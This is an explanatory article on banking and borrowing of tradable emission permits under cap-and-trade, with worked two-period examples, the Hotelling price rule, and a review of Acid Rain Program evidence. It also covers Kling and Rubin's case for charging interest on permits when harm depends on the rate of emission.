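# Banking and Borrowing of Tradable Permits When Harm Comes from a Stock or from a Rate

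## How tradable permits work over time, and two kinds of harm

Under cap-and-trade, a government limits the total amount of a harmful activity and lets firms trade the right to carry it out. The government sets a cap, say a million tons of sulphur dioxide a year from power stations, and issues permits that add up to it. Each permit, which regulators mostly call an "allowance", is the right to emit one unit. Firms receive permits free or buy them at auction, and can then use them, sell them or buy more. At the end of each accounting period, every firm must hold enough permits to cover its emissions. In the US Acid Rain Program, a power plant that comes up short gives up an equal number of future permits and pays a penalty for each missing ton, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *How Do Emissions Trading Programs Work?* The International Carbon Action Partnership's *Emissions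 Trading Worldwide* (2026) counts 41 emissions trading schemes in force, covering 26% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

### Why firms trade

Trade is useful because firms differ in their marginal abatement cost, the cost of cutting emissions by one more unit. This cost usually rises as a firm cuts more, because firms make cheaper changes, such as better lighting and insulation, before expensive ones, such as new furnaces.

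*Emissions Trading in Practice* (World Bank and ICAP, 2021), a handbook for regulators, gives an example with two companies, High-Cost Corp. and Low-Cost Inc. Each would emit 100 units without regulation, and the government wants them to emit 100 in total. It could order each company to cut to 50. If it issues 50 permits to each company instead, Low-Cost cuts to 30 and sells its 20 spare permits to High-Cost, which emits 70, so the total is still 100.

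The handbook uses curves without numbers, but invented numbers give the same outcome. Suppose High-Cost's marginal abatement cost is $7 times the number of units it has already cut, and Low-Cost's is $3 times. If both must cut 50 units, the last unit costs High-Cost $350 and Low-Cost $150, and the total cost is $12,500. After they trade, High-Cost cuts 30 and Low-Cost cuts 70, the last unit costs each of them $210, and the total falls to $10,500. They trade because of the gap between $350 and $150. Low-Cost can cut one more unit for about $150 and sell the spare permit to High-Cost for, say, $250, which leaves both companies better off. Trading stops when their marginal costs are equal, and at that point no other division of the cuts would lower the total cost.

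Montgomery (1972) made this argument rigorous in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*. Hasegawa and Salant (2015) summarize the reasoning in their survey of the field, *The Dynamics of Pollution Permits*. Every firm cuts emissions until its marginal abatement cost equals the permit price. Because all firms face the same price, they end up with the same marginal abatement cost, which is the condition for meeting the cap at the lowest total cost. The regulator doesn't need to know any firm's costs. Abatement costs include the profit a firm gives up by producing less, as well as the price of scrubbers and filters.

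In a market that works well, the starting allocation of permits doesn't affect who ends up cutting. Tietenberg (2003) calls this corollary of Montgomery's "rather remarkable". If High-Cost receives all 100 permits, the companies still finish at 70 and 30, though Low-Cost is now a good deal poorer. Hahn and Stavins, in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, list market power and transaction costs among the things that can prevent this result. They found support for it in some real programmes but not all.

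Another condition, which matters more for what follows, is that a unit of emissions has to do the same harm whichever firm emits it. When a plant's location matters, moving a permit from a remote plant to one upwind of a city increases the harm without changing total emissions. Krupnick and Oates point out that Montgomery saw this difficulty. For simple emission permits, he could guarantee the least-cost outcome only under a very restrictive condition on the initial allocation. Moving a permit between years can raise the same problem as moving it between places.

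### Banking, borrowing and the true-up

Banking means saving an unused permit for a later period. Borrowing means using a future period's permit now and repaying it later. The true-up is the date on which firms must hand in permits to cover their past emissions. Programmes combine banking, borrowing and true-ups in different ways, and the table gives a few of the rules that Hasegawa and Salant reproduce from a 2013 study by Holland and Moore.

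| Programme | True-up | Banking | Borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid Rain Program (US, sulphur dioxide) | Yearly | Unlimited | None |
| NOx Budget Program (eastern US, nitrogen oxides) | Yearly | Yes, with a charge in permits on use of the bank above a threshold | None |
| EU Emissions Trading System (greenhouse gases) | Yearly | Yes, but not from the first phase into the second | In effect, from the next year's permits |
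| Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (north-eastern US) | Every three years | Unlimited | In effect, within the three years |
| Waxman–Markey bill (US greenhouse gases, never enacted) | Yearly | Unlimited | Next year's permits freely; permits two to five years ahead with interest |

Banking is close to universal, while regulators mostly forbid or limit open borrowing. World Bank and ICAP give some practical reasons. A firm that owes permits has a motive to lobby for a weaker cap, or for no cap at all, and the firms keenest to borrow are likely to be the ones closest to bankruptcy. Their cautionary tale is Flybmi, a British regional airline that relied on each new year's free permits to cover the previous year's emissions. When the Brexit negotiations held up the 2019 permits it ran short, and it collapsed that February. (Carbon was surely a small part of the story. Permits came to about 0.3%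 of airlines' operating costs on the flights the European system covered.)

Firms can borrow within a compliance period even where borrowing is banned, because no programme makes them hold a permit at the moment of emission. If the period is three years, a firm can emit in the first year and cover those emissions with a permit issued in the third. Hasegawa and Salant note that this amounts to borrowing and that economic models often overlook it. California limits the practice by requiring firms to surrender permits for 30% of their emissions each year. The European system allowed it because, under the rules the 2021 handbook describes, firms got each year's permits by the end of February, two months before they had to surrender permits for the previous year's emissions.

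Whether a firm wants to bank or borrow depends on discounting, the marking down of future costs. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a cost of $110 due next year weighs the same as $100 today. Firms use a private rate, written *i*, which reflects what their money could earn elsewhere. A planner who weighs costs for society as a whole uses a social rate, written ρ, and the two need not match. A firm gains from banking only if it expects the permit price to grow at least as fast as *i*, since otherwise it would do better to sell the permit and invest the money. (This is the reasoning behind the Hotelling rule, that the price of a freely storable permit rises at the private discount rate.)

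Regulators can also choose the terms of exchange between periods. They can let firms exchange a permit today for one permit in any other period, or they can set a permit interest rate, *r*. In Hasegawa and Salant's example of a 5% rate, a firm that banks one permit gets 1.05 back a year later, and a firm that borrows one owes 1.05. A positive rate rewards firms for cutting emissions early, while a zero rate means one-for-one exchange. The Waxman–Markey bill included a rate of this kind for borrowers only, as interest on distant permits. The NOx Budget Program's charge on large banks of permits worked like a negative rate for savers. EPA's *Best Practices* describes a related tool, the surrender ratio, under which a firm may have to hand in two permits per ton instead of the usual one for emissions from certain sources or at certain times.

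### Flow harm and stock harm

Why would a regulator care when a firm uses its permit? It depends on how the pollutant does its damage.

Flow harm depends on the rate of the activity at the time. For example, nitrogen oxides from car exhaust and power-plant smoke help form summer smog. How bad the air is on a hot afternoon depends on emissions around that time, not on last summer's. A yearly cap controls this kind of harm poorly because a plant can stay within its permits and still emit heavily on the worst days. The Good Neighbor Plan, a US rule on ozone, therefore set a daily limit on plants' emission rates as well as a cap.

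Stock harm depends on the amount accumulated so far, less any decay. Carbon dioxide is the standard example, since the warming in a given year comes from all the gas that has built up in the air, of which that year's emissions are a small part. The stock follows a simple equation:

change in stock = emissions − γ × stock

Here γ is the decay rate, the share of the stock that disappears each year. (A single fixed γ is a simplification for carbon dioxide, which oceans, plants and rocks take up at very different speeds.) Suppose the stock is 200 units, γ is 2% and emissions are 10 units a year. Then 4 units decay in the first year, and the stock grows by 6. If emissions are halved to 5, the stock still grows by 1 unit that year, and it keeps growing toward 250, the level at which decay removes 5 units a year. With a flow pollutant, halving emissions would reduce the harm immediately.

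The two kinds of harm are also opposite ends of a scale set by the decay rate, γ. If γ is 100%, nothing lasts beyond a year, so the stock is just the latest year's emissions and the harm is effectively flow harm. If γ is zero, every unit ever emitted is still there. For a long-lived pollutant, the total emitted matters more than the timing. Emitting a unit a year earlier does add a year of damage, but that year is a small part of the time the unit persists. At a decay rate of 2%, about 82% of a unit remains after ten years.

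Some pollutants do both kinds of harm. Sulphur dioxide irritates people's lungs when they breathe it, and the acid rain it causes builds up in soils and lakes over decades. Leiby and Rubin (2000), in *Intertemporal Permit Trading for the Control of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, designed a banking system for such pollutants, with pure stock harm as a special case.

### Two questions that look alike

The literature on permits over time covers two different problems, and readers can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other. Hasegawa and Salant divide the theory by problem.

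In one planning problem, emissions over the whole programme must not exceed a fixed total, and the planner looks for the emissions path that meets this limit at the lowest discounted abatement cost. The calculation does not include harm. This is the problem studied in the earliest papers on banking.

In the other problem, the planner chooses the path of emissions that minimises the discounted sum of abatement cost *and* harm, so the solution determines total emissions as well as their timing. This requires an estimate of marginal harm, the extra harm done by one more unit of emissions or of accumulated stock, which is often very hard to obtain.

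Economists call the solution to either problem "efficient", so the term doesn't distinguish between them. Tietenberg observes in *Tradeable Permits when location matters* that the optimal allocation depends on how one defines the policy target.

The distinction matters little within a single period. If location doesn't matter, the year's total emissions determine the year's harm, so once the government has chosen the cap, the cheapest way to meet it is also the best. Over several periods, the cheapest way is not necessarily the best. Suppose 100 units of a flow pollutant are emitted over two years, and the harm in each year is half the square of that year's emissions, so each extra unit does more harm than the last. Emitting 50 units each year does 2,500 units of harm, while emitting 90 in one year and 10 in the other does 4,100. Both paths meet the same total, and a planner working on the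 first problem would choose between them on abatement cost alone.

### A two-period example

This section compares the rival policies using one two-period example. In each period, the industry's marginal abatement cost is 100 minus its emissions. Without regulation, the industry emits 100 units per period, the level at which marginal abatement cost is zero. The government issues 50 permits per period. Firms and the planner both use a discount rate of 10% per period.

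If firms can neither bank nor borrow, each period is a separate market of the kind Montgomery studied. At a permit price of 40, firms would want to emit 60 units, because cutting further would cost more than buying permits. Only 50 permits exist, so firms bid the price up to 100 − 50 = 50. Emissions and the price are therefore both 50 in each period.

Abatement costs 1,250 in each period (the area of a triangle 50 wide and 50 high). With the second period's cost discounted, the total is 1,250 + 1,250/1.1, or about 2,386 in today's money.

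The two prices are equal on paper, but to a firm that discounts at 10%, a permit that costs 50 next period costs only 50/1.1, about 45.5, in today's money. Firms would therefore like to use some of next period's permits now, and economists disagree about whether to let them. Some would let permits move freely between periods, one for one, because a firm that cuts emissions at a cost of 50 today when it could cut them for 45.5 later is wasting money. Others would set an exchange rate, so that a firm that shifts emissions to another date also takes account of the change in harm. Leiby and Rubin worked out such a rate, but they concede that the regulator would need to know a great deal about marginal harm to set it, and might prefer to issue the right number of permits each period and forbid banking and borrowing. That alternative is close to a third view, which favours fixing either the price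 or the quantity in each period. The choice between the two goes back to a 1974 paper by Martin Weitzman about regulators who are unsure of firms' costs. *Environmental Economics and Modeling Marketable Permits* (Taschini 2010) explains that if marginal abatement cost climbs steeply while marginal harm is fairly flat, a cap that turns out too tight is very expensive, and a fixed price such as a tax is safer. If harm jumps once emissions pass some threshold, a tax set too low could carry emissions over it, so the regulator does better to fix the quantity.

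## The case for letting permits move freely between periods

When a pollutant is long-lived, and only then, a ton emitted this year is nearly interchangeable with a ton emitted next year, much as a ton from High-Cost Corp. was with a ton from Low-Cost Inc. within a single year. Letting firms trade permits between years should therefore lower the cost of meeting a cap on total emissions over those years.

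Tom Tietenberg set up this problem in his 1985 book *Emissions Trading*, about a decade before most economists took an interest in permits over time. As Hasegawa and Salant describe it, he compared permits to an exhaustible resource, because each one leaves circulation permanently once a firm uses it. He discussed only informally how a market might reach the planner's solution, and he left open whether the regulator should issue all the permits at the start and whether firms should be able to borrow permits.

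### Selling a permit now or holding it

The comparison with exhaustible resources, such as ore in the ground, leads to the same price rule for permits that Harold Hotelling worked out for those resources in 1931. Suppose a firm has a spare permit. It can sell the permit today at price p₁ and invest the money at its discount rate *i*, which gives it (1 + *i*) × p₁ next year, or it can hold the permit and sell it next year for p₂.

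If p₂ is the larger amount, every firm would rather hold. Sellers disappear, which pushes up today's price, and the permits they are saving will push down next year's. If p₂ is the smaller amount, firms do the opposite. They sell whatever they have banked and, where the rules allow borrowing, they also sell permits from next year's allocation and plan to buy replacements later. Today's price falls and next year's rises. Firms have no reason to shift any more permits in either direction only when

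p₂ = (1 + *i*) × p₁

A permit pays no dividend and costs nothing to store, so the only return from holding it is the rise in its price. Under the Hotelling rule, that return has to match what the same money could earn elsewhere.

The rule also minimizes total cost. If the price rises at rate *i*, so does marginal abatement cost, so the last ton cut costs the same in today's money whichever year it falls in. If it didn't, someone could save money by cutting one more ton in the cheaper year and one fewer in the more expensive year. This is Montgomery's single-year condition applied across years instead of across firms.

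In the two-period example, marginal abatement cost is 100 minus emissions and total emissions are 100, so the two prices must add up to 100. The Hotelling rule at 10% makes the second price 1.1 times the first. The prices are therefore about 47.6 and 52.4. Emissions are 52.4 in the first period and 47.6 in the second, so firms borrow 2.4 permits. The discounted cost of abatement falls by 5.4, from about 2,386 to 2,381, or roughly 0.2%.

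That example gives little support for free movement, but the case is stronger if the government issues the same 100 permits as 70 and 30, perhaps to give firms a gentle start. If permits can't move, firms cut 30 units in the first period and 70 in the second. If they can, firms bank 17.6 of the first 70, and emissions are the same as before, 52.4 and 47.6. The table also includes an extreme case in which the government issues no permits until the second period.

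| Permits issued | Discounted cost if permits can't move | Discounted cost with free movement | Saving | What firms do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 2,386 | 2,381 | 5.4 | Borrow 2.4 |
| 70 and 30 | 2,677 | 2,381 | 296 | Bank 17.6 |
| 0 and 100 | 5,000 | 2,381 | 2,619 | Borrow 52.4 |

The saving is about 55 times larger with 70 and 30 than with 50 and 50 because it depends on the initial price gap multiplied by the number of permits moved, and both are about 7.4 times larger. The first permit moved saves the full gap between the two prices, measured in today's money. Each further permit narrows the gap, and the last one saves nothing, so the average saving per permit is half the initial gap. With 50 and 50, the prices are 50 and 45.5 (discounted). The gap is 4.5, so moving 2.4 permits saves half of 4.5 times 2.4, or 5.4. With 70 and 30, the prices are 30 and 63.6 (discounted). The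 gap is 33.6, so moving 17.6 permits saves about 296.

The saving of 296 has two parts. Going from 70 and 30 to an even 50 and 50 saves 291, because abatement gets more expensive the more of it firms do at once, and spreading it out avoids the most expensive cuts. Going from 50 and 50 to 52.4 and 47.6 saves the other 5.4, entirely because of discounting.

The saving that comes from discounting depends on firms and the planner sharing a discount rate, which the example sets at 10%. If the planner's social rate ρ were 3% while firms still used 10%, firms would put off more abatement than the planner would like. Measured at 3%, free movement from a 50/50 split would raise the discounted cost by about 2, but from a 70/30 split it would still save more than 360. So the strongest argument for free movement is probably that it corrects a badly timed issue of permits, and regulators who can't foresee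 costs will often time the issue badly.

### When firms can bank but not borrow

Cronshaw and Brown-Kruse (1996), in *Regulated Firms in Pollution Permit Markets with Banking*, analysed the usual rules, which allow banking but not borrowing. In their model, each firm receives permits every period and must have enough to cover its emissions in that period.

The permit price can't rise faster than the interest rate, since firms would then all buy permits to hold. But it can rise more slowly. Firms that expect a slow rise would like to sell next year's permits today, and the ban on borrowing stops them. One way to write this is

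p₂ = (1 + *i*) × p₁ − λ

where λ is zero if firms have no wish to borrow, and positive if they do and can't. In the 50/50 case the price is 50 in both periods. A firm that could borrow a permit would sell it for 50, have 55 a period later, and buy a replacement for 50. The 5 left over is λ, the profit per permit that the ban rules out.

Rubin (1996), in *A Model of Intertemporal Emission Trading, Banking, and Borrowing*, used one model to study permit markets with and without borrowing. A firm's bank of permits can never fall below zero if borrowing is illegal, but if borrowing is legal, the bank can go negative as long as it is at least zero when the programme ends. According to Hasegawa and Salant, Rubin found that with borrowing the price follows the Hotelling rule and the market is efficient. Without borrowing, the price rises more slowly than the interest rate whenever the ban binds.

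Cronshaw and Brown-Kruse proved that a market with banking alone meets the target at the lowest total cost, as long as no firm is under the kind of profit regulation that governments often impose on electricity companies. (A profit-regulated firm may hold on to permits even when it expects a smaller gain from them, so the permits may not go where they would reduce total cost the most.) This result seems to conflict with the 50/50 example, in which the ban on borrowing costs 5.4.

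Hasegawa and Salant traced the answer to a limit on the planner in the proof. The market's cost has to match an ideal planner's, but this planner may not let cumulative emissions exceed the cumulative number of permits issued, so the planner cannot borrow either. They illustrate the problem with an industry that receives permits only in the final period, like the 0/100 row in the table. Without borrowing, firms must stop emitting in the first period, at a cost of 5,000, more than double the lowest possible cost of the same total emissions. This outcome still counts as efficient under the proof because the planner faces the same restriction.

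A limit like this makes sense for physical goods, because no planner can distribute next year's harvest today. But permits are created by law, and the government chooses when to issue them. Hasegawa and Salant therefore draw a different conclusion from the proof: where firms can't borrow, the market's efficiency may depend on when the regulator issues the permits. Rubin's efficiency result for markets without borrowing requires the same limit on the planner.

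A regulator who bans borrowing because firms might default can still keep the savings by issuing enough permits early. In the example, any split that puts at least 52.4 permits in the first period does as well as completely free movement, because firms will bank whatever they don't need. More generally, the ban loses none of the savings as long as the cumulative number of permits issued never falls below the cumulative emissions firms would choose if they could borrow.

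### How a bank builds up and runs down

With more than two periods, a bank of permits can build up over several periods and then be drawn down. Schennach (1998), in *The Economics of Pollution Permit Banking in the Context of Title IV*, modelled this for the US Acid Rain Program, and the model was published in 2000. Title IV is the part of the law that set up the programme. Phase I, from 1995 to 1999, applied to 263 of the largest and dirtiest generating units, plus others that joined early by choice. Phase II began in 2000 and brought the number of units above 2,000. The yearly issue of permits rose slightly, but so many more units shared it that the programme became much stricter.

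Schennach first considers how marginal abatement cost would change over time if firms couldn't bank permits. If it would rise faster than the interest rate, firms gain by saving permits once banking is allowed, and they keep saving until the cost rises only at the interest rate. For example, without banking, marginal cost would jump on the day Phase II began because the cap tightened suddenly.

Suppose the government in the two-period example instead issues 70 permits a year for five years and 30 a year after that, with the same abatement costs and a 10% discount rate. Without banking, the price would be 30 for five years and then jump to 70. With banking, it would follow this path.

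| Year | Permits issued | Permit price | Emissions | Bank at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 31.7 | 68.3 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 70 | 34.8 | 65.2 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 70 | 38.3 | 61.7 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 70 | 42.1 | 57.9 | 27.0 |
| 5 | 70 | 46.4 | 53.6 | 43.3 |
| 6 | 30 | 51.0 | 49.0 | 24.3 |
| 7 | 30 | 56.1 | 43.9 | 10.4 |
| 8 | 30 | 61.7 | 38.3 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 30 | 67.9 | 32.1 | 0 |
| 10 onward | 30 | 70.0 | 30.0 | 0 |

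The price keeps rising by 10% a year when the permit supply tightens in year 6. Firms save permits until the generous phase ends, then use them up over the next four years. They carry none from year 9 into year 10, because the price rises only about 3%, from 67.9 to 70, and their money can earn 10% elsewhere. From year 10 on, each year's emissions equal that year's permits. Over the first nine years, banking lowers the discounted cost by about 5%.

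In Schennach's model, the outcome depends on the total number of extra permits issued before the cap tightens, not on when they are issued within the generous phase, provided that the bank never runs out early. In the example, the total is 200 (40 a year for five years). More extra permits make the bank last longer, while a larger gap between uncontrolled emissions and the stricter cap makes it run out sooner.

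Banking also makes today's permit price respond to news about the future. If firms learn that abatement will probably become cheaper, they have less reason to save permits, so they emit more now and the price falls immediately. If they expect demand for electricity to grow, they save more permits and the price rises immediately. If that demand grows steadily, the price keeps rising even after the bank is empty, but at a rate below the interest rate.

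These models treat abatement as something firms buy afresh each year, like cleaner coal. *Dynamic Efficiency of Environmental Policy* (Feenstra and Padrón-Fumero, 1996) instead models a firm that has to build up equipment and faces a stricter standard from a known date. The firm can bank permits but not trade them, which isolates the effect of flexibility in time. It invests earlier than it would under fixed standards, emits less than the loose early standard allows, and uses the saved permits to put off full compliance with the strict one. Borrowing has the reverse effect and delays investment. The Hotelling rule also holds here, even without a market. While the firm holds banked permits, the value it places on one more permit grows at the interest rate. If the value grew any faster, the firm would want to bank an unlimited number.

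### Why a yearly true-up amounts to borrowing

In Schennach's model, firms cover their emissions at every moment. Hasegawa and Salant (2014), in *Cap-and-Trade Programs under Delayed Compliance*, asked what changes when firms can wait until the true-up, as every real programme allows. In the two-period example, a single true-up at the end of the second period would make a ban on borrowing ineffective. Firms would emit 52.4 in the first period, cover the extra 2.4 later with second-period permits, and save the same 5.4.

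The permit price therefore has to rise at the interest rate between one true-up and the next, regardless of the rules on borrowing. If it rose more slowly, every firm would sell its permits as soon as it received them, earn interest on the money, and plan to buy permits back just before the true-up. But if every firm is selling, there are no buyers, so the price must adjust until firms no longer gain by doing this. On Schennach's path, this means that once the bank is empty, the price has to climb within each compliance period instead of staying flat. If conditions are the same in the next period, it then drops back and climbs again.

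Delaying compliance often makes no difference in practice. In a 2013 paper, Stephen Holland and Michael Moore proved that prices and emissions are the same under prompt and delayed compliance if the Hotelling rule holds in expectation, meaning that today's price equals the present value of the prices firms expect in future periods. Firms then gain nothing from being allowed to delay. The timing of compliance also makes no difference if the regulator hands out enough permits at the start of the period that firms never need to emit before they hold the permits to cover it.

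The assumption about when firms hand in permits can matter a great deal if the regulator adds permits partway through. Some programmes keep a reserve of permits and sell from it if the price reaches a ceiling. Hasegawa and Salant imagine an economist sizing the reserve for a three-year compliance period with a $25 ceiling. Assuming that firms hand in permits continually, the economist predicts that the price will reach $25 in the fourth quarter and stay there while firms buy steadily from the reserve. But firms don't have to hand in permits until the true-up, so if the price stayed constant, they would have every reason to wait until then to buy. The price therefore has to keep rising. It reaches $25 in the seventh quarter, when buyers empty the reserve at once and the price continues to rise above the ceiling.

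Something similar happened in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative in March 2014. The program had set aside 5 million permits to sell that year if the auction price passed $4, and buyers bought all of them in a single auction.

### Did sulphur dioxide firms bank as the theory predicts?

The Acid Rain Program was the first big test of permit banking. During Phase I, firms received 38.1 million permits, used 26.4 million and banked nearly all the rest, about 30% of the total. They cut emissions by roughly twice as much as the Phase I cap required. Early forecasts of the bank had ranged from 2 to 10 million permits, and many people in the market concluded that firms had saved far too many.

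Ellerman and Montero tested that belief in *The Temporal Efficiency of SO2 Emissions Trading*. In their model, which is much like Schennach's, the price follows the Hotelling rule until the bank runs out. Its inputs were the legal caps, a linear marginal cost curve, and EPA's forecast that emissions without the programme would grow by 0.65% a year. They then compared the bank that cost-minimising firms would have held with the actual bank from 1995 to 2001.

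Ellerman and Montero argued that the right discount rate depends on how risky a permit is as an investment, so they compared monthly returns on permits with returns on US stock indices from August 1994 to December 2001. They found no significant relationship. An investor with a broad portfolio can diversify away risk unrelated to the stock market, so they used the after-inflation return on safe government bonds, between 3% and 5%.

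With a rate of 4%, the simulated bank tracked the real one closely through 1999. In 2000 and 2001 firms drew down 2.8 million permits, which fit the original assumptions less well. The drawdown was consistent with a rate of between 3% and 4% and faster growth in uncontrolled emissions, at 1% to 1.25% a year. By then firms had good reason to expect faster growth. Ellerman and Montero called the banking "reasonably efficient" and admitted that they had previously shared the view that it was excessive.

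Ellerman and Montero also had to explain why the permit price fell from around $150 in late 1994 to under $70 in early 1996. In their simulations, if firms misjudge uncontrolled emissions by 20% in either direction, the 1995 price can be anywhere from $54 to $162, but the number of permits banked that year barely moves from 2.1 million. The mistake changes the abatement needed in both phases by a similar amount, so the difference between the phases, which is the reason for banking, stays about the same. This result holds only if firms can reverse enough of their early abatement, which many could do by changing the coal they burned. The simulations therefore don't support the view of many observers that firms had installed too many scrubbers, couldn't undo the investment, and so ended up with an unplanned bank of permits.

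Ellerman and Montero (2005), in *The Efficiency and Robustness of Allowance Banking in the U.S. Acid Rain Program*, added data for 2002 and reached the same conclusion. But they warned that this resistance to early mistakes came from design features specific to the US programme, and that other banking schemes might not be as resistant.

The test uses only the industry's total, so it could miss individual firms that hoarded or dumped permits. The model also has several uncertain inputs, of which the discount rate matters most. Electricity companies probably used higher rates for their own investments, and one industry study from 1993 used 6% for scrubbers. At a rate like that, the efficient bank would have been smaller and the actual one would look too big. Ellerman and Montero defend their lower rate on the grounds that a permit is a financial asset that a firm can sell at any time, so it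 should earn what other assets of similar risk earn, whatever return the company wants from a power station. That seems right as an account of what firms *should* have done, but it is less clear that they reasoned this way in 1995, when there were hardly any permit prices from which to judge the risk.

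## The case against free movement when the rate of emission does the harm

Ellerman and Montero judged the sulphur dioxide bank only by whether it minimized abatement costs. Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, also counted the harm from emissions. They found that when harm depends on the rate of emission, the emissions path that minimizes abatement costs is often a bad one.

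### Why firms emit too much too soon

According to Hasegawa and Salant, Kling and Rubin start with Rubin's market, where firms can bank and borrow permits freely and the price follows the Hotelling rule. Kling and Rubin then add flow harm and assume that each extra unit of emissions does at least as much harm as the one before.

Because nothing accumulates, the planner can treat each year separately. Each year, firms should cut emissions until the cost of the last unit cut (marginal abatement cost) equals the harm it prevents (marginal harm). If neither costs nor harm changes over time, the best level of emissions is the same every year. The discount rate doesn't affect that level, because the cost and benefit of each cut come at the same time.

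Firms instead let marginal abatement cost rise at the discount rate, in line with the Hotelling rule, so they cut emissions less than the planner would like at the start and more at the end. Kling and Rubin conclude that in many cases, firms that can move permits freely between periods will produce and pollute too much in early periods and too little in later ones.

A firm that borrows a permit gains by delaying a cost. It also brings forward some harm, but other people bear that harm, and exchanging permits one for one between periods gives the firm no reason to take it into account.

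### The example with harm included

Suppose that in the two-period example, the harm in each period is half the square of that period's emissions. Marginal harm then equals emissions, and marginal abatement cost is 100 minus emissions. The two are equal when emissions are 50, so the government's 50 permits per period are the right number.

With free banking and borrowing, firms emit 52.4 in the first period and 47.6 in the second. This saves 5.4 in discounted abatement cost, as before. But discounted harm rises by 16.2, from 2,386 to about 2,403, so society loses 10.8 overall.

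The extra harm has two causes. Firms move 2.4 units of emissions from the second period to the first, which brings forward 119 of harm at 50 per unit. At a 10% discount rate, suffering that harm one period sooner adds 10.8 to its present value. The other 5.4 comes from uneven emissions. Each unit added to the first period does slightly more than 50 of harm because emissions are already high then, while each unit removed from the second would have done slightly less.

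The first permit a firm borrows saves it 50 now and costs it 45.5 later (discounted), a gain of 4.5. The people who breathe the air suffer 50 more harm now and 45.5 less later, a loss of 4.5, so the first permit makes no difference to society as a whole. With each further permit, the firm gains less and those people lose more. On the last permit, the firm gains nothing and they lose 9.1.

The argument doesn't depend on uneven emissions. If every unit did 50 of harm, however many units firms emitted, free movement would still add 10.8 of harm to save 5.4 of cost, just because the harm would come sooner.

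The net loss of 10.8 is only about 0.2% of the combined cost of abatement and harm, but the loss grows quickly in longer programmes. If the government issues 50 permits in each of ten periods and allows free movement, emissions start at 68.6 and fall to 26.0. Firms save 606 in discounted abatement cost, but harm rises by 1,817, and the net loss is about 7% of the combined cost.

According to Hasegawa and Salant, Kling and Rubin suggest that cap-and-trade could leave society worse off than no regulation. In the two-period example, free movement is far better than no regulation. Unregulated firms would emit 100 units in each period and cause discounted harm of 9,545, while abatement costs and harm under free movement total 4,784. With straight-line curves like these, a cap would be worse than no regulation only if it required more than twice the ideal amount of abatement. The outcome Kling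 and Rubin suggest would therefore require a badly chosen cap or curves that aren't straight lines.

There is some evidence that the trade-off matters in the car industry. Kling and Rubin, in *Emission Saved is an Emission Earned*, estimated car makers' abatement costs and simulated replacing conventional regulation with a system that let the firms average, trade and bank emissions. The cost savings were modest, but the effects on the timing of emissions were potentially sizable.

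### Paying interest on permits

Kling and Rubin propose to keep banking and borrowing but change the rate of exchange, which they call "modified banking". They argue that the scheme should be no harder to run than ordinary banking.

In the two-period example, the government would set the permit interest rate, *r*, at 10%, equal to the firms' discount rate. A firm that borrows a permit can sell it for 50 and invest the money, which gives it 55 next period. It then owes 1.1 permits, which cost 55, so it gains nothing. A firm that banks a permit gives up 50 today and gets back 1.1 permits worth 55, the same amount it would have had by investing the 50. Firms therefore have no reason to move permits in either direction, and the price and emissions both stay at 50.

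Anyone who holds a permit now earns a return in two ways, from any rise in the price and from permit interest, and together these have to match the discount rate:

(1 + *r*) × p₂ = (1 + *i*) × p₁

When *r* is zero, the permit price follows the Hotelling rule. When *r* equals *i*, the price is flat, which is what the planner wants if costs and harm are stable. The relevant rate is the firms' own, *i*, even if the social rate ρ is lower, because the interest is meant to cancel the firms' incentive to delay. Leiby and Rubin later extended the idea to harm from a stock, which needs a more general formula.

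A flat price may also make the rules easier to enforce, because a rising price can make under-reporting profitable. Lappi, in *Emissions trading, non-compliance and bankable permits*, modelled firms that risk a fine if an auditor catches them under-reporting their emissions. A firm reports honestly as long as the expected fine for the first unreported ton is at least as high as the permit price. When permits move freely, the price rises at the discount rate and can overtake a fixed schedule of fines, after which the firm under-reports by a growing amount.

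Permit interest only works if the government issues the right number of permits, and that number must allow for the growth of banked permits. To hold emissions to 50 in each period, a government that issued all the permits at the start would need to issue 95.5. Firms would use 50 and bank 45.5, which would grow to 50. If the government issued 100 instead, firms would emit 52.4 in each period.

Kling and Rubin also warn that the scheme's value depends on how far harm is "linear and stationary", where stationary means that a given level of emissions does the same harm every year. Suppose the population downwind grows, so that marginal harm in the second period is 1.5 times emissions. The best emissions are then 50 in the first period and 40 in the second. The price should rise from 50 to 60, a 20% increase that exceeds the discount rate. If the government issues 50 and 40 permits but still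 adds 10% interest to banked permits, the price stays flat. Firms bank too many permits and emit about 45 in each period, at a net loss of 54. One-for-one movement would lose only 12, because it lets the price rise by 10%, which is closer to the ideal 20%.

Hasegawa and Salant take the linearity condition to mean that marginal harm has a constant slope. In an unchanging market the slope hardly matters, since the best price is flat whatever the shape of the curve, but it matters once firms' costs change. Suppose demand for electricity grows, and uncontrolled emissions in the second period are 120 instead of 100. If every unit does 50 of harm, the best price is still 50, and 10% interest still works. If marginal harm equals emissions, the best second-period price is 60, and 10% interest is wrong again. So when costs change, a constant slope isn't enough to make a flat price right. The slope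 must be zero, meaning that every unit does the same harm.

### When a ban is worse

If emissions of 50 in each period are best and the government issues 50 permits per period, it could forbid firms to move permits between periods. That works perfectly in the example, but only because the government has chosen the right schedule. The table gives the net loss to society under four sets of rules, measured against the best possible outcome. "Banking only" means one-for-one banking with no borrowing and a true-up every period.

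| Permits issued | No movement | Banking only | Free movement | 10% permit interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0 | 0 | 10.8 | 0 |
| 70 and 30 | 764 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| 30 and 70 | 764 | 764 | 10.8 | 1.7 |

Free movement always loses 10.8, because firms end up at 52.4 and 47.6 wherever they start. A ban does better only if the government issues between 47.6 and 52.4 permits in the first period, which is a narrow target for a regulator who has to estimate both costs and harm. (Permit interest loses 1.7 under the uneven schedules because the interest slightly changes the total number of permits.)

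The usual rule in real programmes, banking without borrowing, looks rather good here. It prevents firms from moving emissions earlier when the schedule is right, and it lets them correct a schedule that is too generous early on. It fails only when the government issues too few permits at the start. Flow harm complicates the earlier advice to issue plenty of permits early so that a ban on borrowing costs firms nothing, because the extra permits let firms pollute too much too soon.

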